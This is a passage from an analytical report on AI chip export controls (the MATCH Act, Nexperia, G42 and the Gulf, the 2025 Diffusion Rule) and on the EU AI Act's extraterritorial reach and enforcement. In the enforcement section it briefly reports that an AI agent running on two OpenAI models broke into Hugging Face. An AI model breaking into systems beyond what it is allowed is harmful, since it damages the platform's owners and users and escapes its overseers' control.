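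The Dutch therefore gained control over their own licences, although they had to use it more or less as Washington wished. The cost to ASML is harder to see, because its business in China boomed. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the House committee. Some of this was stockpiling. When companies complained that the October 2022 rule had come into force too quickly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to hoard machines and parts. The Dutch rule took effect almost eleven months after the American one, which gave Chinese buyers that time anyway.

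Stockpiling explains only part of the rise. ASML said it was filling older Chinese orders that it had previously lacked the capacity to meet, and a country's share also rises when other customers buy less. American toolmakers also made large sales to China. The committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 with ASML, Tokyo Electron and the three large American firms. Five Chinese companies already under American restrictions were among the five suppliers' top customers.

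### The gaps and the MATCH Act

Many controls apply only to plants that officials have identified as advanced. The House committee gives the example of Huali Microelectronics, which was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai but was not on the Entity List. By the time governments agree that such a plant is advanced, it may already have all its machines.

Servicing is the other gap. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so toolmakers keep engineers at customers' plants full-time. American companies are not allowed to do this work at advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Servicing can bring in up to 25% of a toolmaker's income, so American firms consider the difference both unfair and risky.

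In April 2026, members of both houses of Congress introduced the MATCH Act to close these gaps. The House version, the US Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and plants that the act covers.
- Within 150 days, they either certify that all allied supplier countries have matching controls or name the ones that do not.
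- If they name a country, they apply American controls to its machines and forbid servicing at the listed plants.

The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking steps they could verify. They could lift the American controls when an ally adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls.

The bill covers all immersion DUV machines, regardless of age, and other machines that no "country of concern" makes in high volume at comparable quality. This foreign-availability test excludes allied suppliers because the act would bind them too. The de minimis threshold for these machines would be zero, and existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt. ChinaTalk describes the controls as almost impossible to change once they become law, but the House version expires after five years.

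ASML could hardly ignore such a law, since it depends on American technology and owns Cymer, a light-source company in California. ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as possible penalties.

It is less clear how much the servicing ban would hurt China. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year. But most of the engineers who service them are Chinese and would stay in China if their employers left, and unauthorised dealers already sell spare parts. Chinese plants have reportedly used such parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines for 7-nanometre production. Lasers and other specialised parts would be harder to replace, and the bill is vague about whether suppliers other than the toolmaker could still deliver them.

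Dutch ministers travelled to Washington repeatedly to oppose the bill, and the trade minister left one of the meetings irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. The Dutch government also took its case to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the lead it was meant to protect, according to The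 Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

European resistance has worked before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is different because Washington has been negotiating over chip machines for years and Europe's security does not depend on selling them to China. Both points are fair, but neither makes the Dutch more likely to accept American jurisdiction.

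In December 2026 congressional leaders attached a softened version to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text came out on 8 December, before either chamber had voted. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them the softened version would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China.

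### Nexperia and the 50% rule

US export controls can also apply to a European company because of who owns it. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by a company on it. The rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the list.

A day later the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's decisions, and an Amsterdam court soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government said it feared the loss of Dutch technology and production. But court records showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption.

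China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which left European carmakers short of parts. The Trump administration shelved the ownership rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to *AI and the American Dream*, US Senate testimony by Hudson Institute fellow Feith (2026). A bargain between Washington and Beijing removed the pressure that the American rule had put on the Dutch company's management.

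### Conditions on the Gulf

The Gulf states had no chipmaking machines to withhold from China. Washington wanted them to limit their dealings with Chinese companies, and it could offer them chips in return.

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it needed licences to sell its best chips to some customers in the Middle East. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security made this a general requirement in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau said Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The rule therefore covered country groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5, apart from some close partners.

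The written terms for the Gulf were generous. BIS would generally presume approval unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sellers could send the Gulf certain less powerful chips without the advance notice required for China. But the licence requirement gave American officials a say over every large order of top-tier chips, and they could delay an order without refusing it. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials had slowed approvals of large sales to the Middle East.

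The main test case was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

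Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. In return it got a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers. They signed what Microsoft called a binding assurance agreement on security, worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The American government supported the deal politically but did not publicly guarantee chips. Exports still needed licences, and the large approvals came later.

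The companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders could check only parts of it. Share sales leave records, and an inspector can see whether a data centre contains Huawei equipment. It is much harder to tell who is using the chips over a network, or what engineers tell former partners. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. That made Microsoft the main enforcer of promises made by a company it partly owned and wanted as a customer. The American government's own leverage over G42 was its power to refuse the next licence.

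In this deal, a restriction led G42 to drop Chinese suppliers and buy more from an American one, the opposite of the substitution that critics of controls predict. The company had little choice if it wanted the best AI chips, because Huawei had nothing comparable to sell in large numbers.

### Costs to American suppliers

The companies made the first estimates of their lost sales. Applied Materials expected to lose $250 million to $550 million in sales in one quarter, and KLA expected to lose nearly $900 million in 2023, according to The Diplomat (2023). Both forecasts compared expected sales with what the companies would have sold without the rule, so total sales could still grow.

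Crosignani, Han and colleagues published a more careful study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), as a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They used supply-chain data to compare American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with similar companies whose customers had not. The affected companies' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a total loss of $130 billion. Their profitability and employment also fell, as did bank lending to them. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they found replacements at home or in friendly countries.

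The study covers years of export controls on Chinese firms, so it does not isolate the effect of the October 2022 rule. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may have been too pessimistic given how much China later spent on chipmaking machines. Still, the finding about customers outside the controls suggests that companies withdrew further than the law required, leaving more of the market to Chinese competitors. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the cost to the global chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but does not show the calculation.

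### Did the controls hold China back?

China makes few advanced AI chips. According to the House committee, American officials estimated that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 in 2025. For 2026, Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the United States' 6.89 million. The two Huawei figures do not imply a fall in output, because one B300 is far more powerful than a Huawei chip. Feith and the committee both want tighter controls, but Epoch AI's forecast is similarly low, at less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

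Even the Huawei chips were partly made by Taiwan's TSMC, which produced nearly three million of their processor parts in the belief that they were for another Chinese company. High-bandwidth memory is another obstacle, because China's main memory maker, CXMT, has not managed to mass-produce it.

Feith concludes that the controls are working. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and on current plans they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The heads of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all complained about a lack of chips. Feith argues that the controls did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency, since China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable restrictions. Selling China more chips might not slow that drive, because a vice-chairman of its semiconductor association has said that the purpose of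 importing chips is to catch up better.

The Cairo Review describes the same events as a failure. It cites DeepSeek, whose models nearly matched the best American ones in early 2025, and Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Companies that once bought the best foreign tools now have a reason to buy Chinese ones and help improve them. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that the controls might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers, but said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make.

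Each side's favourite example is weaker evidence than it seems. Solar panels show that China can build an industry without being cut off, but not that cutting it off has no effect on how fast it builds one. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 limits, and could legally sell it there until BIS tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence of good engineering and a badly set threshold than of Chinese chips replacing American ones.

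The effect of losing foreign chipmaking tools would probably differ by type of machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, so Chinese toolmakers could take over much of that market if foreign companies left. China has no equivalent substitute in lithography, and ChinaTalk thinks that losing the use of ASML's machines could end its advanced chipmaking for some years.

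## From 2024: the European Union's AI Act and its reach abroad

The European Union's AI Act, the main market-access rule for AI, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most companies that make frontier models are American, so much of the act's effect depends on whom it binds outside the EU.

### Who has to comply

The act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems, which are products built around a model, such as chatbots or tools for sorting job applications. According to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, Article 2 covers anyone who puts a model or system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and providers and users outside the EU if someone in the EU uses the system's output.

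If a recruitment firm in Dubai uses AI to rank job applicants for a bank in Paris, the act applies to the firm because the bank uses the ranking, even if the firm has no office or server in Europe. A company that moved to the Gulf would therefore still be subject to the act unless it also gave up its European customers.

The act exempts military uses and AI developed solely for scientific research. It also generally excludes models that their developers use only internally and never put on the EU market. An American lab could use such a model to speed up its own research, and the EU would have little authority over that use.

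### What model providers owe

The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of most open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

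The copyright duty has the longest reach. According to a recital to the act, it applies wherever a model was trained, so a company that trained its model in Texas, under American copyright law, still needs a policy for complying with European copyright law.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" owe more. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common approximation for the number is:

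training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it is trained on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. With 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, a developer would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

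DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, so the presumption did not cover one of the strongest Chinese models of its time. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is not dangerous. But any fixed threshold will cover fewer strong models as training becomes more efficient.

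A provider that breaks these rules can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% is the higher amount once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion, even if it made almost none of its sales in Europe.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

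The act's longest list of duties is for "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made most of these changes law in July 2026, days before the original deadline. The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies whose AI systems were already on sale got until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The law also softened a duty to train staff in using AI, and it banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

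According to the regulation, late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for enforcement, a European Parliament briefing found. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said the Commission had joined with the tech industry to deregulate.

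Both accounts can be true. But the Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, and it gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The relief went mainly to companies that build or use AI for sensitive decisions, many of them European.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order changes and impose fines. Two weeks earlier, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models.

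According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

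In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. A recall would take the model away from every European business that relied on it. It would be hard to carry out for an open-weight model, because nobody can retrieve the downloaded copies.

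In late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for the means to check claims about compute and test results.

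Staffing is one reason for the slow start. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office has 145 employees, but only 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" and that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

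### Do companies follow the rules worldwide?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the most detailed prediction of the act's reach abroad in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, two years before the act became law. They distinguished a *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products elsewhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the rules. They thought both were likely for parts of the act.

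Like Bradford, they stressed the cost of making two versions of a product, which is high when compliance requires a change early in development. They expected a *de facto* effect for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal software, but thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. High-risk products would make up an estimated 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market.

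Nobody can test most of that prediction yet, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The best available evidence is about general-purpose models, where Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect "may" also appear.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that model providers can follow to show that they comply with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

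The signatures show that most leading American developers would rather accept the rules than leave the European market. They are weaker evidence that the companies changed their products in other countries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, before the act came into force. OpenAI started attaching information about origin to its AI-generated images in February 2024, although the act's marking rules did not apply until 2026. The companies may have been preparing for European law, but they also had American politicians and customers to satisfy.

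A rule's effect abroad probably depends on which part of the product it covers. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if European rules lead it to remove a dangerous ability before release, Americans get the safer model too. The training summary is public, so people outside Europe can also read it. But a company can show a chatbot notice in France and not in Texas, and it can send its technical documents to Brussels without showing them to anyone else.

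Some governments have adopted similar laws. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much like the EU's high-risk category. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But its threshold of 10^26 operations matches one in an order that President Biden signed in October 2023, before the EU had agreed on its final text. Influence ran in both directions, and California's law is not evidence that the EU led.

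### What companies withheld from Europe

Several AI products arrived late in the EU or came with restrictions, but companies had different reasons.

| Product | What happened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked it in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy: an order from Italy's data protection authority |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but not in the EU until July | Privacy: questions from the Irish regulator |
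| Meta AI assistant | Meta postponed the EU launch in June 2024 and released a text-only version in March 2025 | Privacy: the Irish regulator's objection to training on users' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | From September 2024, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation, which press reports traced to privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones in spring 2025 | Competition: the Digital Markets Act |
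| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Launched in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU in February 2025 | No specific law named |

None of the companies singled out the AI Act, and all six cases began before its duties for model providers applied. Most involved the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open some features to rivals. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on their Macs in October 2024, months before they could use it on their iPhones. The DMA's strictest rules covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, while the AI Act made no such distinction.

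Companies have an incentive to blame regulation for delays that have other causes, such as translation or a shortage of compute, and they can also use a delay as a bargaining move. Still, Meta's licence restriction hurt European developers, who could not legally build on the models, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them. Those developers had to substitute another model, but nobody has published a count of how many did or whose model they chose.

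Some investigations that people blame on the AI Act were opened under other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, over sexual images made with X's Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### What happened to investment after the GDPR

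The claim that regulation drives investment out of Europe rests largely on studies of the GDPR. The best known is *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. They compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States, before and after the law took effect in May 2018. The number of deals a week in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal size fell by 39.6%. In a follow-up, the same economists found a larger decline when the lead investor and the company were in different countries.

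The comparison with the United States removes shocks that hit both places equally, but it has two weaknesses. The original study covered only about four months after the law took effect, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. And if money moved from Europe to America, the comparison exaggerates Europe's loss. If start-ups on each side would have raised 100 and the law moves 10 across the Atlantic, Europe has 90 and America has 110. The gap is 20, although Europe lost only 10. If investors kept the 10 instead, the gap would be 10 and no money would have moved abroad. The headline figures do not separate money that moved from money that investors kept, so they do not give a leakage rate.

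In a second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to disappear and cut the number of new apps by about half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some of those that were never released would have become popular.

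These results are a reasonable warning about the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will apply to small companies with little money for lawyers, but they are a poor guide to frontier AI. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations spends tens of millions of dollars or more on compute alone, and a compliance team adds little to that. Moving its headquarters out of the EU would not exempt it either, because the act also applies to foreign companies that sell to customers in the EU.

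Europe has few leading models. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), in *AI power play*, count 40 foundation models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. These figures match Stanford University's count of notable models released in 2024, so they probably represent one year's output. The act came into force only in August 2024, when Europe already had much less venture capital and compute. The act may have widened the gap slightly, but it cannot explain most of it.

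The Commission has responded with money as well as looser rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced plans to raise €200 billion for AI and promised to "cut red tape", as DW reported.

### Trade pressure from Washington

At the same summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europe against excessive regulation of AI. The Trump administration complains mainly that EU digital laws mostly hit American companies and that the fines take money from American taxpayers. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. Carrying out that threat would have meant using an export control meant for China against European regulators. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its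 own territory.

The dispute grew in summer 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. In July American lawmakers asked for a trade investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million.

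Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that burden its commerce. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the EU's fines on Google now exceeded 2% of the EU budget. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是"301调查"？* (冯, 2026) reports that the Commission had already publicly explained that it fined Google for favouring its own services in search results and for making it harder for app developers to direct customers to cheaper offers outside its app store.

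Both findings were under the DMA, not the AI Act. But a tariff would fall on European exporters of all kinds, who might then press Brussels to be lenient with American AI companies too. 冯 quotes the trade consultant Yan Guangpu, who warns that industries with little connection to technology could suffer most.

It is hard to say how much the pressure has worked. The Omnibus gave companies some of the relief that Washington wanted, but European companies and governments had also been asking for it. The Commission also fined Google despite the threats and began enforcing the model rules on schedule. A better test will come when the Commission has to decide whether to fine an American company under the AI Act.

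### Von der Leyen's pledge to "pace the frontier"

On 16 September 2026 von der Leyen used her annual State of the Union speech to call for slower development of frontier AI. She warned about hacking and self-improving models, and cited company heads who wanted to slow down. The EU would bring the leading American labs together to discuss how public authorities could help (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). It would also work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and warning early of dangers.

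She gave the labs no deadline and did not propose a legal limit on training. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, welcomed her directness but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a plan for what to do if a company could not show that its system was under control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute objected that she had taken her language almost entirely from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Members of the European Parliament were divided, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

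The sceptics are partly right, but location is only part of the problem. The AI Act gives Brussels real power over American models that Europeans use. It gives much less power over the self-improving models that worried von der Leyen, because a lab can use a model it has never sold to build the next one. If the Commission blocked the finished model, the lab would lose its European sales but keep what it had learned.

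Von der Leyen also said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. A year earlier, the Commission had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Nicole Lemke of interface, a European think tank, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe did not need to win the race to build bigger models, but still needed enough expertise in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applying AI. Judging whether a foreign model is safe requires the same expertise.

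In November the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. According to Uuk's newsletter, which cites the Financial Times, the EU hoped a weaker Trump would make a deal more likely, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der Leyen acknowledged that an agreement would take time.

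### The Gulf's response

No Gulf state appears to have copied the AI Act. The closest imitation is in the privacy law of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own civil laws. Its data protection rules are modelled partly on the GDPR, and in 2023 it added a regulation on AI systems that process personal data. The regulation applies only in the zone. When the Commission published the first signatories of its Code of Practice in August 2025, none was a Gulf company.

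The UAE has used investment to build ties with Europe. In February 2025 it agreed with France to invest €30 billion to €50 billion in an AI campus there, with up to 1 gigawatt of capacity. The deal directs Gulf capital to a territory with stricter AI rules than the UAE's.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow some data centres in the kingdom to operate under another country's law. A European customer could then use Saudi electricity while keeping its data under European jurisdiction. The AI Act would still apply to any model or system that the data centre's customers sold in the EU.

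## January to May 2025: a worldwide licensing rule and its withdrawal

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, the Biden administration extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. The requirement had previously covered China, the Gulf states and other countries that BIS considered risky, while buyers in countries such as Poland and Switzerland could order any number of chips without a licence. The new rule was called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually shortened to the Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

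The rule grew partly out of the negotiations over G42. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, explains that Biden officials liked the result but not the months it had taken, and wanted standard terms that other companies could meet. They also wanted to stop the largest data centres from moving abroad. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

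### Three tiers of countries

The rule, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, required a licence for every destination but made exceptions that sorted countries into what commentators called three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence for companies based in these countries |
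| Middle | Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland | Licences up to a national cap, plus separate allowances for approved data-centre operators |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and other states under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial, as before |

As before, the buyer's home country counted too, so an Emirati company with a data centre in Frankfurt could not use the exception for Germany.

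The top tier included ten of the 27 EU members. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), the other 17 were the eleven formerly communist members plus Austria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta and Portugal. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas infers that being a loyal ally was not enough, that Washington wanted countries whose export controls and enforcement were as strict as its own, and that it feared chips might leak to China through parts of Eastern Europe.

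The rule treated EU countries differently, which may have made sense country by country, but the EU is a single market, in which goods cross from Germany to Poland without customs checks. A German company sending chips to a Polish customer would have needed American permission for what EU law treats as a domestic sale. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions" in the market. The European commissioners' *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

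### How many chips the cap allowed

Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

BIS would presume approval until a country reached the cap and then refuse further licences. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap. A country could get up to twice as much if its government gave the US government security assurances, but none had done so by late February 2025, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

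Fifty thousand H100s, the most a country could import in three years, was a lot for a university but not for a large AI company. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that Elon Musk's xAI was training a model on a single cluster of 100,000, though Harithas gives a much smaller figure for the same cluster. Meta was buying 350,000 H100s, and Microsoft planned to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

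The cap alone would not have kept a country out of frontier training. The rule set its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform that many operations in about 58 days. But a country would have had to give nearly its entire allowance to one project, and the frontier would have advanced by the time the project finished.

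Harithas stresses how quickly the cap would shrink. Newer chips have higher scores, so the same allowance would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s, both from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. This emphasis is slightly misleading, since 13,200 GB300s have the same combined score as 50,000 H100s. The country's computing power would stay the same while everyone in the top tier bought more, so it would fall further behind each year.

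The Gulf states wanted far more than this, according to the numbers under discussion a few months later (Chavez 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi state, planned to start with 18,000 GB300s, which would have exceeded the kingdom's basic cap. The UAE hoped for up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year. Even if all were the less powerful B200s, one year's imports would have been more than 20 times its basic cap for all three years.

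### Routes around the cap

The national cap mainly limited companies that had not won American approval. Other buyers could get chips that did not count towards it.

| Route | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 a year |
| National cap | 790 million TPP for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| National cap with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
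| Approved national operator | Per company and country: 1.58 billion TPP by the end of 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 100,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved global operator | At most 7% of the company's own AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company's size |

A national operator could be a local company such as G42, and its final allowance was more than six times the basic cap of the country it was in. A country could have several such operators. The cap therefore did less to limit a country's total than to penalize staying outside the approval scheme.

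To win approval, an operator had to meet the security standards that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services. Its server rooms could have no windows, and it needed either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment, report its chip stocks twice a year and let American officials inspect its records. It also had to prevent the use of its chips for unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. National operators had to give BIS lists of their customers and show that they could prove the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

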